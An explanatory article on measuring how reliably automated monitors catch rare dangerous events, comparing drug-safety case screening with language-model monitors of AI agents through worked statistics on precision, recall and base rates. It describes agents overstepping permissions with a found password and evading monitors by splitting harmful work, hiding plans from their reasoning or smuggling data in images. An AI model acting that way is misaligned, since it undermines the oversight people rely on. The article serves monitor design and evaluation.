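# How reliable automated monitors are at catching rare dangerous events

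## What automated monitors do and how their reliability is measured

An automated monitor is a program that checks a stream of items, such as documents, scans or computer commands, and flags those it classifies as dangerous, usually for a person to review. Organisations use monitors when there are too many items for people to check and a few matter far more than the rest. A monitor's target event is the rare event it is meant to catch.

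Pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines in use, has worked with simple monitors since the 1990s. The oversight of AI agents is much newer. An agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor, and the companies that build agents now rely on other AI models to monitor them. The two fields face a similar problem, and pharmacovigilance has had longer to make and document mistakes. Whether its lessons apply to AI agents depends on how similar the monitored data are in the two fields.

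### A case report, from arrival to warning

Modern drug safety work grew out of the thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s and early 1960s, when a sedative caused severe birth defects. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a programme for countries to share reports of suspected harm. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) covers this history. It was published by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which writes guidance for the field with regulators and companies.

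The basic unit is the case report (in full, the individual case safety report), which records one patient's suspected harm from a medicine. US companies must file one when they have an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect product (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022, *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*). Ball and Dal Pan, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), write that the agency receives nearly two million reports a year from industry, plus several hundred thousand directly from the public.

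Suppose a nurse tells a drug company that a patient's skin turned yellow three weeks after the first dose of a new antibiotic. Company staff check for the four elements. They decide whether the event is serious and whether the prescribing information already mentions it, request missing details, and send the report to the regulator. The report has standard fields (age, drug, dates) and a free-text narrative, and much of the useful clinical detail is only in the narrative.

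Software can now help at nearly all of these steps. Some programs extract details from the narrative and enter them in the fields. Others code the report, turning a phrase like "skin turned yellow" into a standard term from a medical dictionary. Others check the new report against older ones for duplicates, because the patient's doctor may have reported the same episode. A patient is counted twice if the program misses a duplicate, and left out of the count if it wrongly merges reports about two patients. Triage programs then sort the reports so that an expert reads the most important ones first. According to CIOMS, duplicate detection runs on the WHO's global database and on the FDA's, and the Swedish medicines agency uses automated triage, but much of the other work is still experimental.

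A single report of jaundice rarely shows whether a drug caused it, so statistical programs search the whole database for drugs and events that appear together more often than the other reports would predict. Such a pair may be a signal, meaning a possible new harm. Specialists check it against clinical trials, health records and the published literature. If the evidence supports it, the company or the regulator changes the drug's label or writes to doctors.

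People stay involved throughout, in one of two ways. CIOMS calls it "human-in-the-loop" when a person and a machine reach the decision together, and "human-on-the-loop" when the machine decides and a person checks the result. Ball and Dal Pan concluded in 2022 that the algorithms available then still needed a person in the loop. Their performance figures predate today's language models and are weak evidence about current software. Their reason for caution is less dated. They thought full automation would need near-perfect performance where an error could mean missing an important safety signal.

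### An agent's action, from log to alarm

An agent leaves records of the commands it ran, the pages it opened and the files it changed. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, in ordinary language before they act. A monitor is usually a second language model that reviews the actions, the chain of thought or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by the evaluation group METR.

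Suppose an agent is fixing a faulty program, and the fix requires a database that the agent has no permission to open. The agent searches the machine, finds an employee's password in an old file and logs in. The log contains the search and the login, and the agent's chain of thought may include a line about using the password. The monitor receives this record and a description of what counts as unacceptable, then returns a score. If the score is high enough, it raises a flag.

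The response to a detection depends on how the developer has set up the system. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes two responses: automated safeguards and human review. A monitor that runs before each command can stop the login, while one that reads the log an hour later can only alert someone to it. That alert is still very useful if the harm takes longer than an hour to unfold.

Large developers use several layers of checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers in the company's internal system that come before any human response. The lowest layer uses activation probes, which are small classifiers applied to the numerical activity inside a model instead of its text. The layers above it are a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further stage of automated investigation.

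Monitoring is automated largely because agents produce so much text. When METR investigated a single incident in 2026, the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyze them. No team of people could read the everyday output of a company's agents in that much detail.

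Some models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which helps monitors. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that monitors with access to the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions. They also found current models "generally—but not perfectly" open to monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations, supports monitoring the chain of thought but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and could become less effective if developers change how they build models.

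### Why the watcher is often the weaker model

An agent pursuing a goal its developer never approved might try to evade its monitor, for instance by splitting a harmful job into steps that each look innocent, or by leaving the plan out of its written reasoning. Nobody writes a case report to get it past the software, and this is probably the largest difference between the two fields. It affects the choice of monitor, because if a developer uses a copy of the agent to watch the agent, whatever led the agent to misbehave may also lead the copy to let the misbehavior pass.

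One approach is trusted monitoring, in which the developer uses a model it has good reason to consider safe to review the work of a stronger model for which it lacks such reason. The trusted model is usually the weaker one because much of the case for trusting it rests on its weakness. A model that cannot plan and conceal an elaborate deception in tests is unlikely to do so in use. Smaller models also cost less and respond faster, which matters because a monitor that reads everything an agent does adds to the cost of every task, and one that must approve each command before it runs adds a delay.

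Typically, one frontier agent (one at the leading edge of capability) monitors another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Developers often build their monitors from their own internal models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). That paper proposes how independent evaluators working inside an AI company could test its monitoring. They would check several claims separately, including that monitors cover every setting in which the company runs agents internally, that the monitors would detect a rogue agent there, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. A developer can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. For example, replacing a weak monitor with a strong one may well improve detection but make it harder to argue that the monitor can be trusted.

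A weak monitor may fail to recognise a danger in what it checks. To see that a small change to a program opens a security hole, a reviewer needs to understand the program nearly as well as whoever planted the hole. In drug safety, by contrast, the final judge is mostly a medical specialist who is more expert than the software and can usually tell, given time, whether the software made a mistake.

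A monitor can still be useful when it is less capable than the agent it watches. Much misbehaviour is crude and easy to recognise, such as the use of a stolen password, and checking is often easier than doing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, also found that a weak monitor catches more of a strong agent's misbehaviour when it has more computing time, and that the extra time helps more if the monitor can see the agent's chain of thought. A developer can therefore make up for some of a monitor's weakness with extra computing time, but would have to measure how much misbehaviour still gets through, especially when a strong agent has designed it to evade the monitor.

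### Counting hits and misses

Suppose testers give a monitor 200 items, knowing that 100 are target events and 100 are harmless. The monitor flags 90 of the target events and one of the harmless items.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target events | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless items | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Total | 91 | 109 | 200 |

Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of target events that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 10%.

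Precision is the share of flagged items that are target events: 90 out of 91, or 98.9%. Its medical name is positive predictive value.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, which in this example is one in 100, or 1%. It is easily confused with the share of flags that are false alarms, which is one in 91, or 1.1%. The two figures are close here only because the testers used equal numbers of dangerous and harmless items.

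Prevalence is the share of all items that are target events. It is 50% in this table, but no stream of drug reports or agent logs has a prevalence that high. When target events are rare, a monitor with the same recall and false positive rate has much lower precision.

Most monitors score each item and flag those above a threshold that somebody has to choose. A lower threshold catches more target events but also flags more harmless items. Recall alone therefore means very little, since a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%. CIOMS advises setting the balance between missed events and false alarms according to the consequences of each. The popular F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (about 0.94 in the table), instead gives the two equal importance, which is an odd choice if a miss can lead to a death and a false alarm takes up ten minutes of a reviewer's time.

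Accuracy, the share of all items that the monitor classifies correctly, can be high even when the monitor misses every rare event. In the table it is 189 out of 200, or 94.5%. But if one item in 10,000 is a target event, a program that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.99% and a recall of zero. CIOMS gives the example of a database of a million reports in which a tenth have a duplicate, so that a pair drawn at random has a one in ten million chance of being a match. A program that declared every pair distinct would be right 99.99999% of the time and would never find a duplicate. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Norén, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) opens with the danger that apparent accuracy can hide how little a system is worth in practice.

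Recall also depends on what counts as an item, which is a pair of reports for duplicates but could be a single command or a whole transcript for an agent. If a transcript contains five dangerous commands and a monitor flags one, its recall is 20% by command and 100% by transcript. The transcript figure may be fairer if a single flag is enough to bring in a person. Recall also depends on how monitors are combined. If two monitors each have 90% recall and the second sees only what the first has flagged, the pair has 81% recall. If both see everything and either can raise a flag, the pair reaches 99%, but only if their misses are independent. Two monitors built from the same model could well miss the same things.

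Someone must then decide which items are target events. CIOMS points out that organisations differ over how sure they must be before they call two reports duplicates, and that experts often disagree about whether the evidence shows that a drug caused an event. Reviewers can disagree about agents' actions too. One may see a forbidden workaround where another sees a sensible reading of vague instructions, so the monitor's measured recall will depend on the reviewer.

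Precision is the easiest of these quantities to measure in daily use. People review the items the monitor flags, and precision is the share that turn out to be dangerous. This review gives no information about recall, as CIOMS notes, because the missed events are among the items nobody reviewed. AISI had this problem with a monitor that looks for AI models cheating on the institute's tests. Staff measured the monitor against examples of cheating they had identified by hand, but the institute still presents its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

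## What rarity does to precision, workload and the recall required

A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a precision of 98.9% when half the items are dangerous. On a real stream the false positive rate may well stay at 1%, but a far larger share of the items are harmless, so more of the alerts are false and precision falls. Bayes' rule gives the new precision.

### Precision by Bayes' rule

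The monitor flags a share of all items equal to prevalence × recall correctly, and a share equal to (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate wrongly. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

Suppose a million items arrive each day and ten of them are dangerous. With 90% recall, the monitor catches nine and misses one. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless items, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Precision is 9 out of 10,009, or 0.09%. At two minutes per alert, review takes about 334 hours a day, which requires 42 people working eight-hour shifts.

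The rule is easier to use with odds. Before any monitoring, the odds that an item is dangerous are 1 to 99,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. Here that ratio is 90, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 1,111, and nearly all flags are still false alarms.

For a precision of 50%, meaning even odds that an alarm is real, the monitor needs a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. At 90% recall, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%, which would reduce false alarms from 10,000 a day to nine. Raising recall barely improves precision. A monitor that caught all ten events but kept its 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 0.10%.

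Figures for the unflagged items can mislead in the opposite direction. About one in 990,000 of them is dangerous, so a vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.9999% of the items the monitor passes are harmless, although 99.999% of all items would be harmless with no monitor.

Drug safety has even more extreme cases. In the CIOMS example of duplicate reports, a database of a million reports contains about 500 billion possible pairs, of which 50,000 are true duplicates. A program that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce 500,000 false matches, or ten for every true duplicate.

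These calculations assume that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when prevalence changes. That is reasonable for software with a fixed threshold, provided the dangerous and harmless items stay similar, but it is doubtful for people. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones, where a flag meant they thought sabotage was at least 50% likely. If one assignment in a hundred were sabotaged, those rates would produce about 55 true flags and 3,435 false ones per 10,000 assignments, a precision of 1.6%. The paper presents this as an illustration and not a forecast, because auditors who knew that sabotage was rare might flag less.

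### From computer break-ins to hijacked agents

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, for a prevalence of 20 in a million. Even a detector that caught everything would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 to reach a precision of 66%. With the same false positive rate and a more realistic recall of 70%, precision would be 58%. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be around 2%, and Axelsson expected that people would by then ignore the alarm.

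Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not the ability to recognise intrusions, limit what such a detector can do. The limit depends on how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Nobody had tested that in computer security, so Axelsson relied on research from power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. Several detectors with published results had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for this imaginary site, though the best came close to the required rate. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in intrusions, and the same could easily happen with AI agents.

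Tests of monitors for AI agents often leave out prevalence. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors meant to notice when an agent behaves abnormally or follows an attacker's planted instructions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues built had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen hijacked session scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 87.9% of the time. AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so it doesn't show how precision falls when attacks are rare. With attacks in 2% of sessions, the detector's precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. With attacks in 0.1% of sessions, its precision would be 0.4%.

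Precision also depends on the kind of harmless session being monitored. At the same 2% attack rate, that detector's precision was 11.7% against ordinary sessions and 3.9% against harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. Abbasi and colleagues also ran a published monitoring prompt on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. On one benchmark it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones, which implies a precision of 32% at a 2% attack rate. On another it flagged 87% of hijacked sessions and 31% of harmless ones, which implies a precision of 5%. Precision fell by a factor of six even though recall was almost the same. A developer therefore has to measure the false positive rate on its own traffic, which at least takes little effort, since nearly all of that traffic is harmless.

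Some papers now report precision at a stated prevalence, including *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict an agent's misconduct. Once recall and the false positive rate are known, this precision can be calculated without further testing.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Whether a precision of 0.09% is acceptable depends on what a miss costs. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If an item has probability p of being dangerous, flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and letting it pass costs p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

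p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This threshold comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Elkan pointed out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Suppose a two-minute review costs $2 and a miss costs $100,000. The threshold for reviewing an item is then about 0.002%, or one chance in 50,000. A flagged item in the million-item stream is far above that threshold, with an average chance of about one in 1,100 of being dangerous. The day's reviews cost about $20,000 and avert $900,000 of harm, assuming that reviewers recognise every true alert in time to act on it. The monitor would be worth running as long as a miss cost more than around $2,200.

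If a miss costs $1 million, the threshold drops to one in 500,000, which is below the prevalence, so without a monitor it would pay to have people read all million items. With the monitor, only one in 990,000 unflagged items is dangerous, so it no longer pays to read those, and the monitor's main benefit at these costs is the reading it saves.

The threshold applies to each item's probability of being dangerous, not to the average precision of all the alerts. Some of the 10,009 alerts will be much less likely to be dangerous than others, so a good average can include thousands that are not worth two minutes of review. A review also costs $2 when the alert is true, so the exact threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. Elkan warns against cost tables that leave out such costs, but a miss is so expensive here that the omission barely changes the threshold.

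A more serious difficulty is that a monitor's score is often not a true probability. Suppose developers train a monitor on a set in which half the items are dangerous, and it gives an item a 99% chance of being dangerous. Elkan proved a formula for converting such a figure to a different prevalence, assuming nothing else about the items has changed. At ten dangerous items in a million, the 99% becomes about 0.1%, so anyone who read the raw score as a probability would overstate the chance of danger by a factor of about a thousand.

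The cost rule also assumes that an organisation can buy as much careful review as it wants. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to check, and reviewer fatigue could have the same effect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. The paper's detector had a precision of about 97% or more on test runs in which 87% of the agents failed. At a 1% failure rate, with 63% recall and a 10% false positive rate, its precision would be 6%.

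Five reviewers working eight hours at two minutes an alert can handle 1,200 alerts a day, so if the monitor screens a million items a day, its false positive rate can be no higher than about 0.12%. Recall is then whatever the monitor achieves at that false positive rate. Fixing the number of reviewers also implies a dollar cost for a miss, even if nobody has stated it. If the least suspicious alert the team has time to review has one chance in 5,000 of being dangerous and costs $2 to review, the organisation is acting as if a miss cost about $10,000. A manager who thinks a miss would cost far more than that has a good argument for hiring more reviewers.

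### Recall from the misses an organisation can tolerate

Required recall follows from how many misses a year are tolerable and how many target events there are:

required recall = 1 − (tolerable misses per year / target events per year)

Ten dangerous items a day make 3,650 a year. A monitor with 90% recall, which looks respectable in a test, misses 365 of them. To average one miss a year, it would need 99.97% recall.

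If misses occur independently, a monitor that averages one miss a year still has a 63% chance of at least one miss in any given year. A 95% chance of a year with no misses requires a recall of about 99.9986%.

Rarity lowers the recall a monitor needs. If there are ten target events a year instead of ten a day, a monitor with 90% recall misses an average of one a year. But rarity also lowers precision, so a monitor for very rare events may have acceptable recall and still be unusable because of its false alarms.

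Other safeguards also lower the recall required. If permissions or backups prevent harm from all but one in a hundred missed events, then about 37 of 3,650 events would cause harm if missed. A recall of roughly 97% would keep the average at one harmful miss a year, provided the monitor catches these events at least as reliably as the others. That assumption is questionable when an agent is trying to get past all the safeguards at once.

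The number of target events is uncertain because an organisation sees only the ones it catches. A monitor that catches 3,285 events a year misses 365 if its recall is 90% and 3,285 if its recall is 50%.

### Two filters in series

A single monitor will rarely have both a recall of 99.97% and a tolerable number of false alarms, so developers combine monitors. In a series, or cascade, the second monitor checks only what the first has flagged. If the two make their errors independently,

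recall = r₁ × r₂

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

The likelihood ratios multiply too, as *Agentic Security* (2026) explains in a study of AI systems that test computer security. Suppose items go to review only when two monitors with independent errors both flag them, and each monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On the million-item stream, the pair catches 8.1 events a day on average and raises about 100 false alarms. Compared with one monitor, precision rises from 0.09% to 7.5% and review time falls from 334 hours a day to under four, but the pair misses about one more event a day.

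When a second monitor checks only what the first one flags, it cannot recover events that the first one missed. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) describes this limit in a system where a language model checks the findings of a conventional security scanner. The first stage is therefore usually sensitive enough to miss very little, and the second is more exacting. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes the same order in public health, notably in HIV testing, where the second test can be slow and expensive because few people need it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) applies it to a language model. A probe that uses little compute scores everything, and a prompted model that uses more compute checks only the items whose scores fall between two thresholds.

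The two monitors' errors are least likely to be independent on harmless items. Those that reach the second monitor are not typical, since the first has already flagged them by mistake, probably because they look dangerous. *Agentic Security* assumes that the second stage repeats the first stage's answer on some share of the items the first stage got wrong. If that share is 10%, the second monitor in the example passes about 11% of the false alarms instead of 1%. Reviewers then get nearly 1,100 false alarms a day instead of 100, and precision is 0.7%. If the share is 100%, the second stage removes no false alarms. The paper warns that two stages using models from the same family, with different prompts, tend to fail on the same inputs.

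### Two monitors in parallel

In parallel, both monitors read everything and either can raise a flag. If their errors are independent,

recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

With the same two monitors, false alarms nearly double. Four such monitors would reach 99.99% recall, which at ten events a day means less than one miss a year, but they would also raise about 39,000 false alarms a day.

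Shared errors affect the two arrangements differently. The table shows the limits for a pair of monitors, each with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, on the million-item stream.

| Arrangement | Errors | Recall | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | Independent | 81% | 100 | 7.5% |
| Parallel | Independent | 99% | 19,900 | 0.05% |
| Either | Fully shared | 90% | 10,000 | 0.09% |

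Compared with independent misses, shared misses raise recall when both monitors must flag an event (a series) and lower it when a flag from either is enough (a parallel pair). For misses that are only partly shared, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep, adds terms to the formulas for covariance, the degree to which two tests succeed or fail together.

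Building the monitors separately does not make their misses independent. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. In 1984 they ran every version on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But several versions failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict, and on some cases eight of the 27 failed together. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

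Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a mathematical model of such coincident failures. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the model's central idea is that some inputs are harder than others for any program somebody might write. To apply it to monitors, let θ be the chance that a newly built monitor misses a particular target event. One monitor's miss rate is the average of θ over target events. Two monitors both miss an event with probability θ², so their joint miss rate is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. The pair therefore does worse than independence predicts whenever some events are harder than others.

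Suppose a monitor misses 2% of the easier target events and 82% of the hard ones, and one event in ten is hard. Its overall miss rate is 10%. If two such monitors missed events independently, both would miss the same event 1% of the time. But if their misses are independent only within the easy and hard groups, both miss 6.8% of events, nearly all of them hard. There is more reason to expect overlap between AI models, since they may have learned from much the same data and apply the same instructions. Experimenters can measure how much their errors correlate.

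Combining verdicts can make a system worse when events are rare. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an ensemble of detectors for AI-generated images had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of one of the individual detectors. If one image in a hundred were AI-generated, the ensemble's precision would be 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector.

### Several chances to catch one agent

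An agent that carries out a harmful plan in several steps gives its monitor several chances to notice. If the monitor catches each step with probability r, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one flag in k steps is

1 − (1 − r)^k

A monitor that catches only 60% of harmful steps would catch 99% of plans with five harmful steps. This is encouraging for anyone who has to watch a strong agent with a weak monitor, but it depends heavily on the five chances to catch each plan being independent. If whatever hides one step also hides the others, the figure stays at 60%. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, uses a simple model for cases in between, in which all the chances share a single outcome with some probability and are otherwise independent. When that probability is 20%, the monitor catches 91% of five-step plans, and at 50% it catches 79%.

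False alarms accumulate in the same way, and over more steps. If an honest agent takes 200 steps to finish a job, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps independently, 87% of such jobs will contain at least one flag. A developer who measures recall per plan should therefore measure false alarms per job, because a per-step rate would make the monitor look better than it is.

Stool tests for bowel tumours show how little a second test can add. Terhaar sive Droste, van Turenhout and colleagues (2012), in *Faecal immunochemical test accuracy in patients referred for surveillance colonoscopy*, tested 1,041 people at raised risk the day before a colonoscopy, and 451 of them gave a second sample from another day. One test caught 28% of advanced adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. If the tests were independent, two would be expected to catch 48%. In practice, two tests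 caught 33% (13 out of 40), while the share of people with a positive result rose from 11% to 19%. With only 40 cases, the confidence interval runs from 19% to 49%, which just includes the 48% expected under independence. Terhaar sive Droste and colleagues then used the independence formula to project that five rounds of screening would catch 81%.

That projection may be too optimistic. *Effectiveness, benefit harm and cost effectiveness of colorectal cancer screening in Austria* notes that flat growths seem to bleed less than others, so a test that looks for blood may miss the same growth every time. A monitor can likewise repeatedly miss a technique it does not recognize. If an agent smuggles data out inside image files over five steps and the monitor never opens images, it will miss all five steps.

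An agent that knows about the monitor is a harder problem than shared errors, because the 60% catch rate is an average over the steps in some test, and the agent can choose the kinds of steps that the monitor tends to miss. Later chances to catch the agent are also worth less than earlier ones. If the agent's first step is to steal a password and the harm follows within seconds, only the first of the five chances is useful.

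Developers can check two monitors for independence by testing them on known target events. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* explains how repeated tests on such cases reveal departures from independence. The most useful figure is the second monitor's recall on the events that the first one missed. This falls below the second monitor's overall recall when the two share blind spots, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains for medical tests. Measuring it requires many target events, because a test set with 100 of them and a first monitor with 90% recall leaves only ten misses to test the second monitor on.

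## How many cases it takes to measure recall

A test set with 100 target events is small even for judging one monitor. If the monitor catches 90 of them, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 84%. A larger set would reduce this uncertainty, but someone would first have to find more target events, which is the task the monitor is meant to do.

### Why precision is cheap to measure and recall is not

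Reviewers read alerts anyway, so measuring precision takes very little extra work. If about half the alerts are real, labelling 400 of them measures precision to within about five percentage points. CIOMS warns that these labels are suitable only for evaluating the model that produced the alerts. A developer who changes the model has to label more alerts, because the new version will flag items that nobody has labelled.

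Measuring recall takes a random sample of the whole stream, which contains very few target events. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, showed how the number of items to label, N, grows as events become rarer:

N ≈ r(1 − r) / (w² × prevalence)

The sample needs r(1 − r)/w² target events, where r is recall and w is the standard error of the estimate, roughly half the margin of error. For a recall of 90% and a margin of error of five percentage points, w is 0.025 and the sample needs 144 target events. If one item in 100,000 is dangerous, reviewers must label about 14.4 million items to find that many.

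Lawyers face this problem when they review documents. Each side in a lawsuit may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions, and software helps find them. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, complain that vendors advertise samples with a "margin of error of ±5%" or "±2%", which require 385 or 2,400 documents. Those margins apply to a share of all documents, but recall is the share of relevant documents that the software finds. If one document in a hundred is relevant, a sample of 2,400 contains about 24 relevant documents, and software that found all 24 could still have a recall of only 88%. If one in 100,000 is relevant, the sample has about a 2% chance of containing any relevant documents.

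### The exact bound and the rule of three

Suppose a monitor catches x of n target events, and the n events are a random sample of all those in the stream. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the recall L at which a result at least this good would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (from k = x to n) C(n, k) × L^k × (1 − L)^(n − k) = 0.05

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k events from n. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that recall is at least L.

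If the monitor catches all n events, the sum has a single term and the equation becomes L^n = 0.05. The highest plausible miss rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. If the monitor misses none of 30 events, its miss rate could still be about 10%, and if it misses none of 300, the rate could still be about 1%.

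The table gives the smallest number of target events needed to demonstrate a given recall with 95% confidence. The last column gives how many randomly chosen items reviewers would have to label, on average, to find enough events for a test with no misses.

| Recall to demonstrate | Events needed, none missed | Events needed, one missed | Items to label at one event in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 1.4 million |
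| 90% | 29 | 46 | 2.9 million |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 5.9 million |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 30 million |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 300 million |

A stream of a million items a day delivers those 300 target events within a month, but nobody knows which items they are. At two minutes an item, labelling all 30 million takes a million hours, or about 500 people working for a year. To demonstrate the 99.97% recall that kept misses to one a year, a monitor would have to catch all of about 10,000 target events, which would take nearly three years to arrive.

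A monitor that is good enough can also fail such a test. One with a true recall of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 events, so a developer who wants a fair chance of showing 99% recall needs either a much better monitor or a larger test that allows some misses. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, work out this trade-off for document review. To show 80% recall, the software can find either 14 out of 14 relevant documents or 135 out of 158. They add that a test requiring a perfect score is fragile, because one wrongly labelled document can decide the result.

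Grossman and Cormack accept recall for comparing methods under the same conditions, but regard a supposedly precise estimate for one particular review as pseudo-science. Lewis and colleagues, however, derive rules for ending a review that give a valid guarantee of recall, given a random sample of relevant documents. Prevalence explains much of this disagreement. In one of the rarer document categories that Lewis and colleagues tested, about one document in 410 was relevant, so finding 14 relevant ones takes under 6,000 labels, which is practical in a large lawsuit. At a prevalence of one in 100,000, finding 14 events takes 1.4 million labels, and 14 events are only enough to demonstrate a recall of 80%.

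### Auditing the items nobody flagged

A check that takes less work is to sample only what the monitor passed. Lawyers call this an elusion test, and elusion is the share of unflagged items that are target events. According to the law firm Sidley, a court-appointed special master described the usual sample as 1,000 to 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on a sample size of 2,399, which is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points.

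Two points is a huge margin when events are rare. In the million-item stream, the monitor catches nine dangerous items a day and leaves about 990,000 items unflagged. Suppose auditors read 3,000 of those and find nothing dangerous. By the rule of three, up to one unflagged item in 1,000 could still be dangerous:

lowest plausible recall = caught / (caught + unflagged × 3/n)

= 9 / (9 + 990,000 × 3/3,000) = 9 / 999, or about 1%

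The audit found no misses, but that result is consistent with any recall from 1% to 100%. To rule out more than one miss per 990,000 unflagged items, the auditors would have to read about three million unflagged items without finding a dangerous one. A monitor with a true recall of 90% would usually fail that audit, because three million unflagged items would contain three misses on average.

The same test works much better when events are common. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, gives an example in which 3% of 150,000 documents are relevant and the review has found 4,000 of them. An elusion sample gives an estimate of 60 to 810 missed documents, so recall is between 83% and 99%. This range is tolerable because even 810 misses would be few compared with 4,000 finds, whereas the million-item stream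 has 990 possible misses and only nine finds.

A small sample can also make recall look better than it is. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which software has found 1,000 relevant documents and missed 3,000, for a recall of 25%. Auditors who sample 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the rejected ones will estimate 31% on average. About one time in twenty, they will find nothing relevant in the rejected sample and estimate 100%. Webber points out that people who audit their own work therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small.

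Webber also recalculated results from a US government-run contest in document search. One team had an estimated recall of 78%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 93%. The standard approximation at the time, which assumes symmetrical errors, gave an upper limit of 107%. In simulations of large legal searches, 95% intervals from that approximation contained the true recall only 86% of the time. Exact bounds or the Bayesian method Webber recommends are safer when events are rare.

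Repeating an audit until it passes makes the pass weaker evidence. If one unflagged item in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing no dangerous items and passing. If the developer responds to each failed audit with a change that leaves that rate the same, and then draws a new sample, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 22.5%. Lewis and colleagues describe this bias in legal practice, where teams often resume work after a failed test and stop at the first pass. A developer should decide in advance how many attempts to make and report all of them.

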